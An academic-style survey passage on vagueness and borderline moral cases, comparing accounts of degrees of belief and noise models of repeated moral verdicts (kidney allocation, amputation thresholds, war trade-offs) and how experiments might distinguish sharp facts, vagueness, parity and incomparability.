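Schiffer wants to define a borderline case, roughly, as one that a person in ideal conditions could have this special doubt about. Wright objects that the definition fails whether or not vagueness causes the doubt. If the vagueness of "bald" causes it, then the doubt is an effect of vagueness and can't be what vagueness consists in. If it doesn't, the same doubt could arise about anything. For example, a neurological disorder might produce it about whether it will snow tomorrow.

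Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, adds two characters who understand vague words well but lack the kind of doubt Schiffer describes. Tim is a convinced epistemicist who multiplies his degrees of belief when he judges a conjunction. Hugh is always certain, even when he contradicts what he said the day before. A judge like Hugh would report 100% confidence on every occasion and still reverse his verdict on the kidney patients, so stated confidence may not reveal a borderline case. Wright nevertheless thinks that Schiffer's kind of doubt is real and common.

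### Belief that does not add up to one

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, rejects the division into two kinds of belief and relaxes additivity instead. On his account, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is *determinately* true. Suppose a judge gives a 20% chance that the amputation is determinately permissible, a 10% chance that it is determinately not permissible, and a 70% chance that nothing settles the question. The judge then believes "it is permissible" to degree 0.2 and "it is not permissible" to degree 0.1. These add up to 0.3 rather than 1, and the shortfall of 0.7 is the extent to which the judge treats the question as indeterminate. The judge still fully believes that the act is either permissible or not, as classical logic requires. If the judge gives no chance to indeterminacy, the shortfall is zero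 and the degrees of belief follow the ordinary laws of probability.

Field wants to explain why it seems misguided even to speculate about whether a borderline rich man is rich. People can sensibly wonder about many questions whose answers nobody will ever learn, such as what is happening deep inside a particular black hole. On Field's account, treating a question as indeterminate means refusing to divide one's full confidence between the two answers.

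A judge who is certain that a case is borderline should therefore believe both the claim and its negation to degree 0. Field's view thus rules out being 50% confident in a claim one recognises as borderline, which is awkward if people commonly describe themselves that way. Dietz raises a related objection in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*. Someone may believe to degree 0.5 that a coin will land heads and to degree 0.5 that it is green, with the same degree of belief in each negation, yet think the colour claim much likelier to be indeterminate. Field's rule forbids this, because a person's degrees of belief in a claim and its negation already fix how indeterminate they take the claim to be. Field could answer that nobody who suspects the colour is borderline should believe both the colour claim and its negation to degree 0.5, but that answer assumes the point in dispute.

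Ordinary ignorance can also make the total fall short of 1. Suppose a judge with little medical knowledge will say only that the chance of A outliving B is between 30% and 60%. The judge's minimum figures are 0.3 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation, a total of 0.7, although one patient may plainly outlive the other. Field replies that such a judge could adopt an exact probability without being misguided, and that these minimum figures follow different mathematical laws from the degrees of belief in his theory. A questionnaire that recorded only the total could not distinguish this ignorance from doubt about a borderline case.

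### One credence for both

The simplest alternative is that ordinary credence covers vagueness too. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, Keefe (2016) explains how a person's middling belief that a man is tall could reflect uncertainty about whether he rightly counts as tall, even if the person assumes there is no fact of the matter. This keeps the noise model's description of the judge without assuming a hidden fact. However, it gives a credence of 0.25 for the shiny, old coins, and it is hard to say what has a 50% chance of being so if nothing settles the question.

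N. J. J. Smith offers a more elaborate version, in which claims can be partly true and a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth. Suppose a surgeon thinks it 80% likely that amputating would save 1,000 lives and 20% likely that it would save 2,000. If "amputating is permissible" is true to degree 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, the surgeon should believe it to degree 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Degrees of belief calculated this way follow the laws of probability when nothing is vague, and the rules for degrees of truth when the facts are known.

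Keefe objects that people who know all the facts would then have to agree exactly, because each person's degree of belief would equal the degree of truth. Yet Bob may be readier than Cam to call the same borderline man tall. The objection is even stronger for moral cases, where well-informed judges differ far more than Bob and Cam do. Keefe also doubts that anyone could measure such beliefs. Researchers usually measure a degree of belief by the odds at which a person would bet, but no result settles a bet on a borderline claim. Forcing the person to choose between two options is no more reliable, since they may pick arbitrarily.

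Keefe concludes that a theory of vagueness should not dictate any one attitude to borderline cases. Asked whether a borderline case of a tall man is tall, people say that they don't know, that he neither is nor isn't, or that he is "tall-ish". They sometimes partly believe the claim and sometimes have no belief that a number could describe. Supervaluationists and epistemicists can both accept all of this. If Keefe is right, a 50% verdict on a moral case is poor evidence for any theory of why the case is hard.

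### Testing whether moral confidence adds up

Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, tested additivity on moral judgements. They use "moral Bayesianism" for the view that confidence in moral judgements has the structure of probability. In three online studies, participants read about dilemmas with two incompatible outcomes, such as a country admitting African refugees or sending them back. Each participant rated only one of the two outcomes on a slider from "not at all" to "very much", and the researchers converted the slider's position to a number from 0 to 100. For each dilemma, they added the average ratings of the two outcomes and measured how far the total was from 100.

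In the first study, with 389 people, ratings of belief came closer to 100 than ratings of desire. This makes sense because someone can strongly want both tea and coffee but cannot be confident both of getting only tea and of getting only coffee. The second study, with 355 people, added moral dilemmas and asked how appropriate each course of action was. The average distance from 100 was as follows.

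| Attitude | Average distance from 100 |
|---|---|
| Belief | 7.04 |
| Moral judgement | 10.75 |
| Desire | 16.62 |

Moral judgements were significantly closer to additivity than desires were. They did not differ significantly from beliefs, but a direct test of whether the two were alike was inconclusive. In the third study, with 717 people, desires about moral matters were associated with moral judgements and were closer to additivity than other desires.

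These results suggest that moral judgements resemble beliefs more than desires, but they provide little evidence about borderline cases. Only about 5% of the moral ratings in the second study were near the middle of the scale, and 19% were at or near one end, so most participants were not reporting the kind of doubt at issue. The measure also treats totals of 89 and 111 alike, whereas Field predicts totals below 100. Schiffer's rules pass the test as easily as ordinary probability does, because under both, degrees of belief in a claim and its negation add up to 1 when the facts are known.

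Showing each participant only one outcome stopped people from deliberately making their answers add up, but it also hid how any individual would have rated both. Suppose half the participants would rate both outcomes at 20 and the other half would rate both at 80. The two averages would each be 50 and total 100, although each participant's own ratings would total either 40 or 160. The question is also ambiguous, since "to what extent do you deem it appropriate" could elicit either confidence or a degree of rightness. Sending refugees back is not the negation of admitting them in the relevant sense, because someone might consistently find both policies appropriate, or neither.

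### Questions that stay open

Field's account fits baldness well, but moral cases may be different. Sud, in *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, describes Regina, who has promised to attend a party and meets a stranger in need of help on the way. The stranger's need grows from trifling to serious across a sorites series. Once people accept that Harry is borderline bald, they are confused if they keep wondering whether he is bald. But Regina can sensibly wonder what she ought to do even if she knows that she is in the middle of the series and will never find out. Sud says that such middle cases don't feel as if there is "no fact of the matter".

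This persistence seems to favour a sharp moral fact, since people normally wonder about things that have answers. Chang takes the same kind of persistence as a sign of parity. Sud accepts neither view. He explains the contrast between Harry's case and Regina's by the purpose of each question. Someone who can't say whether Harry is bald can ask how many hairs he has, and the answer supplies all the information they wanted. Regina has no such substitute, because a more precise sense of "ought" would not tell her what to do. Her question would therefore stay open even if nothing settled it, and Sud concludes that there is no hidden fact about what she ought to do.

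If Sud's explanation is right, the feeling of a hidden fact is weak evidence that there is one, because people would have the feeling either way. His explanation also complicates Field's view, because judges who keep wondering about a moral case may divide their full confidence between the two answers. Their degrees of belief would then add up to 1 even if the case were as indeterminate as Harry's baldness. Sud relies on his own and other philosophers' reactions, not on a survey, and he limits the claim mainly to what a person ought to do all things considered. He allows that people stop wondering about borderline cases of words such as "generous". The question "Whose claim is stronger?" might be more like "Is he generous?" than like Regina's question.

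### What a survey would have to ask

To distinguish 50% confidence from the view that no answer is right, a survey would have to ask the same judge to rate "A's claim is stronger" and "A's claim is not stronger" separately, preferably some time apart, without saying that the ratings should add up to 100. The judge would also have to rate a conjunction of two unrelated claims of this kind. The views predict different ratings for judges who have all the relevant facts.

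| State of mind | A's claim is stronger | A's claim is not stronger | Two such claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 50% confidence | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Schiffer's vagueness-related belief | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Certainty of a borderline case, on Field's account | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty that the patients are on a par or incomparable | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The conjunction question needs a control, because some people may not multiply probabilities even when nothing is vague. If a judge also gives 50 to the claim that two fair coins will both land heads, their 50 for the moral conjunction is not evidence about vagueness. A judge whose answers match the first row need not believe in a hidden fact either, since people might have ordinary credences in vague claims too.

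The survey would therefore have to ask about the fact directly. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, observes that people are reluctant to say either "yes" or "no" when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would be. By contrast, ignorance explains their reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. The survey could ask whether someone who knew everything about the two patients could say whose claim was stronger. Judges who answered "no" would then have to choose between "there is a right answer that nobody could know" and "no answer is right", or the survey would count epistemicists among their opponents.

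"No answer is right" also has to be a separate option from "the claims are equally strong" and "I don't know". The wording should cover only whose claim is stronger and leave who should get the kidney for another question. A judge who thinks nothing settles whose claim is stronger may still feel, as Regina does, that there is something to work out about who should get the kidney.

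## What the temperature measures on each view

Most records of moral verdicts show only which option each judge picked and contain no answers to questions like these. A researcher who fits a noise model to the picks will get a temperature whether or not there is a fact about which option is better. What the temperature measures depends on how the picks came about. The sharp-fact view, the vagueness view and the view that some options can't be ranked each explain this, and all three explanations lead to the noise model's formula or something close to it.

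### Error around a fact

On the sharp-fact view, the temperature measures how far a judge's typical impression is from the truth. Suppose patient A's claim to the kidney really is stronger than B's. Each time a judge considers the pair, their impression of how much stronger A's claim is may be too high or too low, and they name A if it is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is twice the true gap, the judge names A 69% of the time. The logistic formula works in nearly the same way, with errors whose standard deviation is about 1.8 times the temperature.

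Independent errors tend to cancel. Averaging 16 impressions divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4, so the gap becomes twice the standard deviation, and the average favours A 98% of the time. The result is the same whether one judge looks 16 times or 16 judges look once each, as long as the errors are unrelated. Judges who can only name a patient provide less information, but the majority verdict of 17 of them would still be right about 95% of the time. A hospital that accepted the sharp-fact view could therefore become more accurate by asking more people.

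Errors that judges share do not cancel. Suppose every judge holds A's past drinking against A by 0.8 of a standard deviation too much. The true gap is 0.5 on that scale, so the judges see a gap of −0.3. Each of them names A only 38% of the time, and the average of 16 impressions favours A only 12% of the time, so asking more people makes the result worse. The fitted temperature cannot be used to detect this bias, because a shared bias shifts the estimated values and leaves the scatter unchanged.

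Averaging does not reduce the kind of ignorance that epistemicists describe either. Suppose that "permissible" really begins to apply at 1,400 lives, while verdicts on the amputation split evenly at 1,000. A poll of a million people would locate the even split very precisely but bring us no closer to the boundary at 1,400. For an epistemicist, the temperature measures the scatter in people's reactions, and people could remain just as ignorant of the boundary if the scatter disappeared.

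### A threshold drawn at each asking

If "permissible" is vague, the same scatter can arise without any misperception. A judge who has to answer yes or no must put the threshold somewhere, and might use a different sharpening each time. Suppose that the judge draws one at random at every asking, and that the base-10 logarithm of the threshold follows a logistic distribution with centre 3 (1,000 lives) and scale 0.5. The judge permits the amputation whenever the number of lives N is at least as large as the threshold drawn, so

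P(amputating judged permissible) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log₁₀ N − 3) / 0.5)).

This gives 12% at 100 lives, 50% at 1,000 and 88% at 10,000, which is exactly the noise model's curve with log₁₀ N − 3 as the value gap and a temperature of 0.5. But this judge knows how many lives are at stake and applies the chosen sharpening correctly, so the temperature here describes the width of the borderline range. About 80% of the thresholds lie between 80 and 12,500 lives, and halving the temperature would narrow that range to 280 to 3,500.

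Averaging looks just as effective here. At 2,000 lives, the amputation is permissible on 65% of single draws and on about 91% of averages of 16 drawn thresholds (taken on the logarithmic scale). On the sharp-fact view this rise is a gain in accuracy, but on the vagueness view averaging only locates the middle of the distribution more precisely, and the middle sharpening is no more correct than the others.

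The logistic curve does not quite fit vagueness, because it never reaches zero or one. It implies that one threshold in 400 is low enough to permit amputating someone's arm to save one life, and no admissible sharpening permits that. A believer in vagueness should cut off the curve's tails, so that verdicts split only inside the borderline range, whereas random error leaves some chance of a wrong answer in every case. The difference is hard to observe, because detecting a rate of one in 400 takes hundreds of repetitions, and people would give a few odd answers anyway by pressing the wrong button.

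The comparison between vagueness and measurement error is more than a century old. According to *Borel on the Heap*, the mathematician Émile Borel used the bell curve of measurement errors to model how people apply words such as "heap", and cited statistical fluctuation against the idea that such words have sharp boundaries. The curve alone cannot support that conclusion, because an epistemicist can accept the same fluctuation around a hidden boundary.

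Later models of vague judgement combine two sources of scatter. A person has an imprecise impression of a magnitude, such as a man's height, and compares it with a personal criterion for "tall" that also varies. If the two vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. An impression with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a criterion with one of 0.8 give a total standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and swapping the two values gives the same total. The fitted temperature therefore mixes misperception with vagueness. Giving judges the exact height in centimetres should remove most of the misperception, so the remaining scatter would better reflect variation in the criterion. In the amputation case, the number of lives is stated exactly, though people may still have only a rough sense of how much worse 2,000 deaths are than 1,000.

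### What gives sharpenings their weights

A set of sharpenings by itself only divides claims into those true on all of them, on none, or on some. Figures like 12% and 88% also require a measure, a rule that assigns each group of sharpenings a share of the total. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, describes the simplest rule, which is to count the sharpenings. A sentence true on 90% of them is then determinate to degree 0.9. The claim that amputating is permissible at 900 lives but not at 950 is false on every sharpening, so it has degree zero. This approach therefore avoids the difficulty that MacFarlane found in Schiffer's rules.

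The degree to which an act is permissible depends on how sharpenings are counted. In the earlier illustration, the threshold lies somewhere from 200 to 5,000 lives. If every whole number in that range counts as one sharpening, 801 of the 4,801 thresholds are 1,000 or lower, so amputating to save 1,000 lives is permissible to degree 0.17. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the logarithm of the number of lives, the degree is 0.5. Nothing in the idea of a sharpening favours either scale.

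Williams acknowledges that a privileged way of counting is contentious when there are infinitely many sharpenings, and suggests that the weights might represent something else. If the indeterminacy is about an open future, the weights could be objective chances. If it comes from undecided meanings, they could depend on how well each group of sharpenings fits the facts that give words their meaning. He expects any such construction to be controversial.

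Researchers could avoid the problem by inferring the weights from the verdicts. But the claim that the temperature measures the width of the borderline range would then be empty, because anything that scattered people's answers, including tiredness, would count as making "permissible" vaguer. The weights must come from a source independent of the verdicts they are supposed to explain.

*Measuring Graded Membership* (2016) reports three experiments that located the typical blues and typical greens in a space of colours, and recorded how blue or green people judged the shades in between to be. The locations of the typical shades, combined with a theory of graded membership, predicted a degree of blueness for each intermediate shade, and people's judgements supported the theory. A similar study of the amputation would have to establish how close saving 1,000 lives is to the clear cases on either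 side. That depends on whether distance is measured in lives or in their logarithm, so the earlier difficulty about counting applies here too.

### Inconstancy on purpose

The derivation also assumes that the judge varies the threshold, but someone who knows a case is borderline could give the same answer every time. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, argues that it can be rational to be inconstant. In his main example, Alpha enters a machine, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about his own welfare, and can invest a small sum now to make Omega rich. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 to him and refusing 10. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90.

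Suppose the machine gives Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival. Investing is then worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest every time. If the prize shrinks, he should keep investing until the riches are worth only 20 to him, instead of 100, and always refuse below that. If his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities to average with. Investing is better on one sharpening and refusing is better on another. Williams discusses a rule called Caprice, which permits any act that is best on some sharpening, and one called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses among those acts at random, with a weight on each. If the experimenters wiped his memory and repeated the offer many times, he would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse, even with the same prize each time.

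In principle this separates ignorance from indeterminacy. Alpha's choices should switch completely at a prize of 20 if he is ignorant of a fact, and stay mixed at any prize above 10 if there is no fact. Williams says he would expect a switch at one value if epistemicism were true. Likewise, on the sharp-fact view, a judge who handles uncertainty perfectly has no reason to give a split moral verdict unless the options come out exactly equal, whereas on the vagueness view a split may be rational. Real judges are far from perfect, so a mixed record could be error on either view. The argument also depends on controversial premises, including that personal identity is what matters in survival and that indeterminacy requires no change to classical logic.

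In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, the published version of the paper, Williams (2014) holds that once people have resolved an indeterminate matter capriciously, the choice constrains what they may choose later. In the amputation case, a judge who has permitted the operation at 900 lives should not then forbid it at 950. With the distribution above, a judge who draws a new threshold for every question would give that pair of answers 24% of the time, as would a judge whose errors are independent. A judge who keeps one threshold for the whole session would never give it. Researchers could check how often the pair occurs in data with several related questions per session. If judges kept the same threshold permanently, each would have a temperature near zero, and the width of the borderline range would show up only in differences between judges.

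### Two values and a shifting weight

The kidney case has no threshold to draw, but a judge weighing years of life against years of waiting can vary the weight given to each. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in Lemma 4 of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a fully rational person who does this will look like someone who makes random errors. The paper is about when an AI assistant will defer to a human, but the lemma applies to anyone who has to pick between incomparable options.

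The proof is short. Suppose that the judge has two values and no settled way of trading one off against the other. Let Δ₁ be the advantage of option x over option y on one value, and Δ₂ its advantage on the other. The options conflict when Δ₁ and Δ₂ have opposite signs. (The inequalities that introduce the idea in the paper seem to contain a sign slip, since as written both values favour x.) A judge who is forced to pick draws a weight w between 0 and 1 for the first value, gives the rest to the second, and picks x if

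wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂ > 0, or equivalently Δ₂ + w(Δ₁ − Δ₂) > 0.

Only w is random. Benavoli and colleagues give it a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, which is close to a bell curve when its spread is small. If w has mean t and standard deviation τ, the left-hand side of the inequality has mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|. Therefore

P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

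where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

This is Thurstone's version of the noise model, with the weighted average of the two values as V. The denominator acts as the temperature, but it varies from pair to pair. If x is ahead by 10 on both values, the denominator is zero and the judge always picks x. If x is ahead by 10 on one value and behind by 10 on the other, the denominator is 20τ. Noise therefore grows with the conflict between the options, even though the judge perceives both values correctly and makes no slip.

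Suppose the mean weight is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.1. Let A be ahead of B by 10 on years of life and behind by 10 on waiting time, and let A+ be the same as A but 0.2 higher on years of life.

| Pair | Years of life | Waiting time | Average gap | Standard deviation | First patient chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +10 | −10 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| A+ against B | +10.2 | −10 | 0.1 | 2.02 | 52% |
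| A+ against A | +0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100% |

The small improvement argument describes these verdicts. As with the extra week of life, no single temperature can produce them, because the last two rows both have an average gap of 0.1.

A large enough improvement clearly shifts the judge's choices. If A gains 5 on years of life, 25 times as much as before, its lead over B has a mean and standard deviation of 2.5, and the judge picks the improved A 84% of the time.

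### Noise that varies from pair to pair

The pattern rules out a constant temperature, but not noise in general. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) studies models in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their values divided by a distance between them. The distance represents how different the options are in kind, and so how hard they are to compare. Two versions of patient A are close together, so even a tiny difference in value decides between them, while A+ and B are far apart.

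Economists have known of such cases since at least 1958, when Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described a consumer in this position. A story attributed to L. J. Savage, and retold by He and Natenzon, describes a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony, even after the shopkeeper brings out a slightly better bicycle.

The distances in these models must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A+ to B cannot exceed the distance from A+ to A plus the distance from A to B. He and Natenzon prove that a model of this kind fits a set of choice probabilities if and only if the probabilities satisfy moderate transitivity. For example, if people choose X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, they must choose X over Z more than 60% of the time. If the temperature is constant, they must choose X over Z more than 80% of the time. The kidney figures satisfy moderate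 transitivity but violate this stronger condition. Xing's result, by contrast, leaves the sizes of the value gaps open because it puts no restriction on how attention varies between pairs.

Lemma 4 is a model of this kind. Its denominator, τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|, obeys the triangle inequality, and in the example the distances are 0.02 from A+ to A, 2 from A to B and 2.02 from A+ to B. But the distance need not reflect incommensurable values. In a 1969 experiment that He and Natenzon describe, inmates of a Michigan prison judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Rectangles have exact areas, so noise that varies by pair is not evidence that a fact is missing.

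A defender of the sharp-fact view can therefore use the whole derivation. Suppose the correct weight is 0.5, and judges who aim for it miss by 0.1 on average in either direction. The verdicts are then 50%, 52% and 100%, as before, but the shifts in weight now count as errors. Someone who traces hard cases to vagueness can use the same numbers by treating each weight as a sharpening of "stronger claim". Williams defends a reduction of this sort in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. He argues that decisions between conflicting values are decisions under indeterminacy, and that his theory predicts the features that Chang had identified in such decisions.

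### Slips and shifting weights together

The comparison of A+ with A does show where randomness enters. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, distinguish response noise, which affects the answer after a person has compared the options, from preference noise, which affects the person's standards before the comparison. In choices between gambles, response noise alone predicts that people will pick a plainly worse gamble much more often than they do, while preference noise alone predicts that they never will, though they sometimes do. A realistic model of moral verdicts would probably also need both kinds of noise, with a shifting weight to explain the hesitation between A and B and occasional slips to explain the rare vote for A over A+.

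Leaving out one kind of noise can distort the estimated values as well as the temperature. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, a person chooses between $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates around a central value that slightly favours the safe $5. With both kinds of noise present, the person still takes the gamble 53% of the time, because fluctuations towards boldness change the difference between the options more than equal fluctuations towards caution. A researcher who assumed only response noise would conclude that the person likes risk. Similarly, someone who fits a single temperature to moral verdicts could assign a judge weights that the judge does not typically use.

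Extreme cases also count against treating all inconsistency as error. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober find it reasonable to assume one fixed preference plus error when people are highly consistent, but unsatisfying when the supposed error rate approaches 50%. They suggest that people may rank the options differently on different occasions and always choose by their ranking at the time.

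In their example, an academic meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student offers two of three places, and the academic picks the one closer to that day's class. Over the term, the academic chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The majorities form a cycle, even though the academic ranks the three places consistently by distance on each day.

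The same thing can happen with three kidney patients and three considerations. Suppose a judge goes by years of life on a third of days, by waiting time on another third and by dependent children on the rest. The patients rank A, B, C by years of life, B, C, A by waiting time and C, A, B by dependent children. The judge then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A noise model in which the better option in each pair is chosen more often cannot fit these verdicts, even with a separate temperature for each pair, because V would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

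Circles of this kind require at least three values, so they cannot arise from Lemma 4's two. With two values, the judge's answer on each pair depends only on whether the weight drawn is above or below some break-even point, so the majority always matches the verdict given by the judge's median weight. A circle in the verdicts would show that the judge's standards change in more than one respect and that no single ranking accounts for the majorities, though there could still be a correct ranking that the judge keeps missing.

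If a judge's ranking shifts but all the verdicts come from the same mixture of rankings, the rate for X over Y plus the rate for Y over Z can exceed the rate for X over Z by at most 1. A judge who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a rate of 70% would be impossible for such a judge, even though the majority choices would still fit a single order. They found that the data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

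### Whether the average weight is already a ranking

The lemma offers awkward support for parity or incomparability. Benavoli and colleagues describe the mean weight t as the one the judge intends to use. With t = 0.5, the improved A+ scores 0.1 higher than B on the judge's intended standard. That makes A+ better than B, if only slightly, which contradicts the third premise of the small improvement argument, that A+ is not better than B. The weighted average plays the role that V played in the noise model, and a judge who has such an average in mind merely applies it unsteadily.

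A believer in parity needs a version of the model that doesn't single out one weight as correct. Suppose that a rational person may give years of life any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. All three premises of the small improvement argument are then true, as in Rabinowicz's model. A judge who draws weights uniformly from the whole range picks A over B 50% of the time, while one who draws uniformly from 0.45 to 0.6 picks A 67% of the time. Neither judge is closer to the truth about the patients, because both use only permissible weights. The fitted mean and spread describe a judge's habits, and only the conflict |Δ₁ − Δ₂| depends on the patients.

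Strict incomparability leads to different verdicts. If preferring either patient is a mistake, the judge has no reason to use a weight. The judge might toss a coin, which gives 50% for A against B and 50% for A+ against B, until the improvement adds enough weeks to make the patients comparable. The temperature for the incomparable pairs is then in effect infinite. The judge might also pick whoever appears on the left, which would look like a very low temperature if A always appeared there. Parity with shifting weights predicts that the share of verdicts for A rises gradually as A improves, whereas coin-tossing predicts that it stays flat and then jumps. The jump would look more gradual in pooled data if it came at different points for different judges.

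### Gaps too small to notice

A judge can also hesitate without any conflict between values, because they have trouble telling which option is better. In another model that Benavoli and colleagues discuss, a judge who is allowed to decline does so whenever the gap between the options is below some limit. If the judge has to choose, Thurstone's formula gives the probability of each answer, and errors occur mostly when the gap is small. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from true incomparability, which requires more than one value.

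The difference shows up when the size of the gap and the degree of conflict vary separately. In the table, the limit and the standard deviation of the noise in each option's value are both 1, and the shifting weight is the same as before. The percentages are for a judge who must pick.

| Advantages on the two values | Average gap | Better option chosen, limited discernment | Better option chosen, shifting weight |
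|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and 0 | 0.1 | 53% | 100% |
| +3 and +1 | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| +22 and −18 | 2 | 92% | 69% |

If judges may decline to answer, one with limited discernment would decline only for the pair in the top row. One who treats every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as permissible would decline only for the pair in the bottom row, where weights below 0.45 favour the other option. Offering both judges the same three pairs would therefore tell them apart. The test is less decisive against the view that discernment improves when options are alike, which again makes noise vary from pair to pair. On that view, the judge with limited discernment would notice the 0.2 and find the bottom pair hardest.

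### What should change the temperature

Different accounts can fit the same verdicts, so it is more useful to ask what would raise or lower the temperature. Better medical information should help a judge who is making errors about the patients, but should do little for one who knows all the relevant facts and is choosing between sharpenings. A stipulated definition of "permissible" should make the second judge use the word more consistently, but should not bring the first any closer to the truth. Some changes are poor tests because several accounts predict the same effect. For example, if a week of reflection halves the temperature, the judge may have corrected mistakes, settled on one sharpening or committed to a weight.

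| Account of the verdicts | What the temperature measures | What should lower it | What should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fact that people can discover | Size of the judge's errors | Better information, more time, averaging independent looks | Polling more people who share a bias (this does not make the majority right) |
| Sharp fact that nobody can know | Scatter of people's reactions | More uniform use of the word (without revealing the boundary) | Further facts about a case the judge already understands |
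| Vagueness | Width of the borderline range, given a measure over sharpenings | A more precise word, or keeping to one sharpening | Further facts that leave the case borderline |
| Parity, with a shifting weight | Spread of the judge's weights times the conflict between the options | Commitment to one weight, or options that conflict less | A small improvement to one option |
| Incomparability, with an arbitrary pick | Nothing about the options | A fixed habit of picking, or a change that makes the options comparable | More careful weighing |
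| Limited discernment | Smallest gap the judge can reliably notice | Training, or a clearer presentation of the options | Removing a conflict while the gap stays the same |

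## Experiments on repeated moral verdicts and on permission not to rank

Asking the same person for a verdict more than once could help to distinguish these accounts, and so could letting people decline to rank the options. Researchers have done both, but mostly in separate experiments.

### The same kidney pairs, asked again

Keswani and colleagues report on 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons between patients in need of a kidney. Six pairs of patients were repeated, and each person judged each pair between six and ten times. The share of changed answers ranged from 6 to 20%, depending on the pair. People changed their answers least when one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly split. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions, so the figures may describe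 people who are more diligent than most.

These rates reflect more inconsistency than they seem to. Keswani and colleagues measure steadiness by how often a person gives their more frequent answer to a pair. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would give the rarer answer only about 34% of the time on average, because whichever side came up more often would count as their usual answer. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance. The averages also don't show whether everyone wavers a little or some people pick at random while the rest never waver.

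People were less consistent on pairs that were difficult for them, but Keswani and colleagues computed difficulty from a fitted noise model. They estimated each person's weights from the unrepeated comparisons and counted a pair as difficult if the fitted gap between the patients was close to zero. A noise model with a constant temperature already predicts more reversals at small gaps, so the finding does little to support their conclusion that the instability is more than random noise. The fitted gap is also divided by the person's temperature, so every pair looks difficult for someone who answers erratically.

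Another finding was that people who spread their weight over more features answered less consistently. The fitted regression predicts that someone who relied equally on all eight features would give their usual answer about 16 percentage points less often than someone who relied equally on two, at the same difficulty and response time. This fits the idea of a shifting weight better, because a judge who balances many considerations has more weights that can shift. However, careless clicking could look similar, because a model fitted to random answers gives small weights to many features.

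Some of the change was gradual. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Errors that are independent from one moment to the next would not produce this trend. People who answered consistently also tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A sharper test with the same data would compare reversals within sessions to reversals between them. Judges who adopt a weight for the day and keep to it should reverse themselves between sessions but rarely within one, while momentary slips should cause reversals about equally often in both cases.

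### One ranking or several

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a summary of a conference paper, describes a test of whether people's moral preferences are transitive. The choices of all 28 participants were compatible with a model in which each person has a single ranking and, despite errors, chooses the higher-ranked option more often than not. None of the 28 therefore showed clear evidence of circular majorities like those of the academic with three meeting places. The model performed poorly when the researchers set tighter limits on the error rate. All 28 participants' choices also fitted a model in which a person's ranking varies from choice to choice but is always transitive, and a statistical comparison favoured this second model.

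The result is evidence against a fixed ranking with only occasional slips, but not against the usual noise models. Thurstone's model and the logistic model both belong to the favoured class, because their fluctuating values put the options in some order at any moment. Proponents of each of the three views can interpret this mixture of orders in their own way, just as they can interpret shifting weights.

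### Trade-offs in a war dilemma

People can be much more consistent than the kidney verdicts suggest. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save more soldiers than it killed civilians. In each of 21 scenarios, participants chose how many million civilians to sacrifice. The scenarios varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many of them each civilian death would save, from 1.17 to 7. Everyone went through the scenarios twice, once with civilians who had opposed the war and soldiers who were conscripts, and once with either civilians who had supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered.

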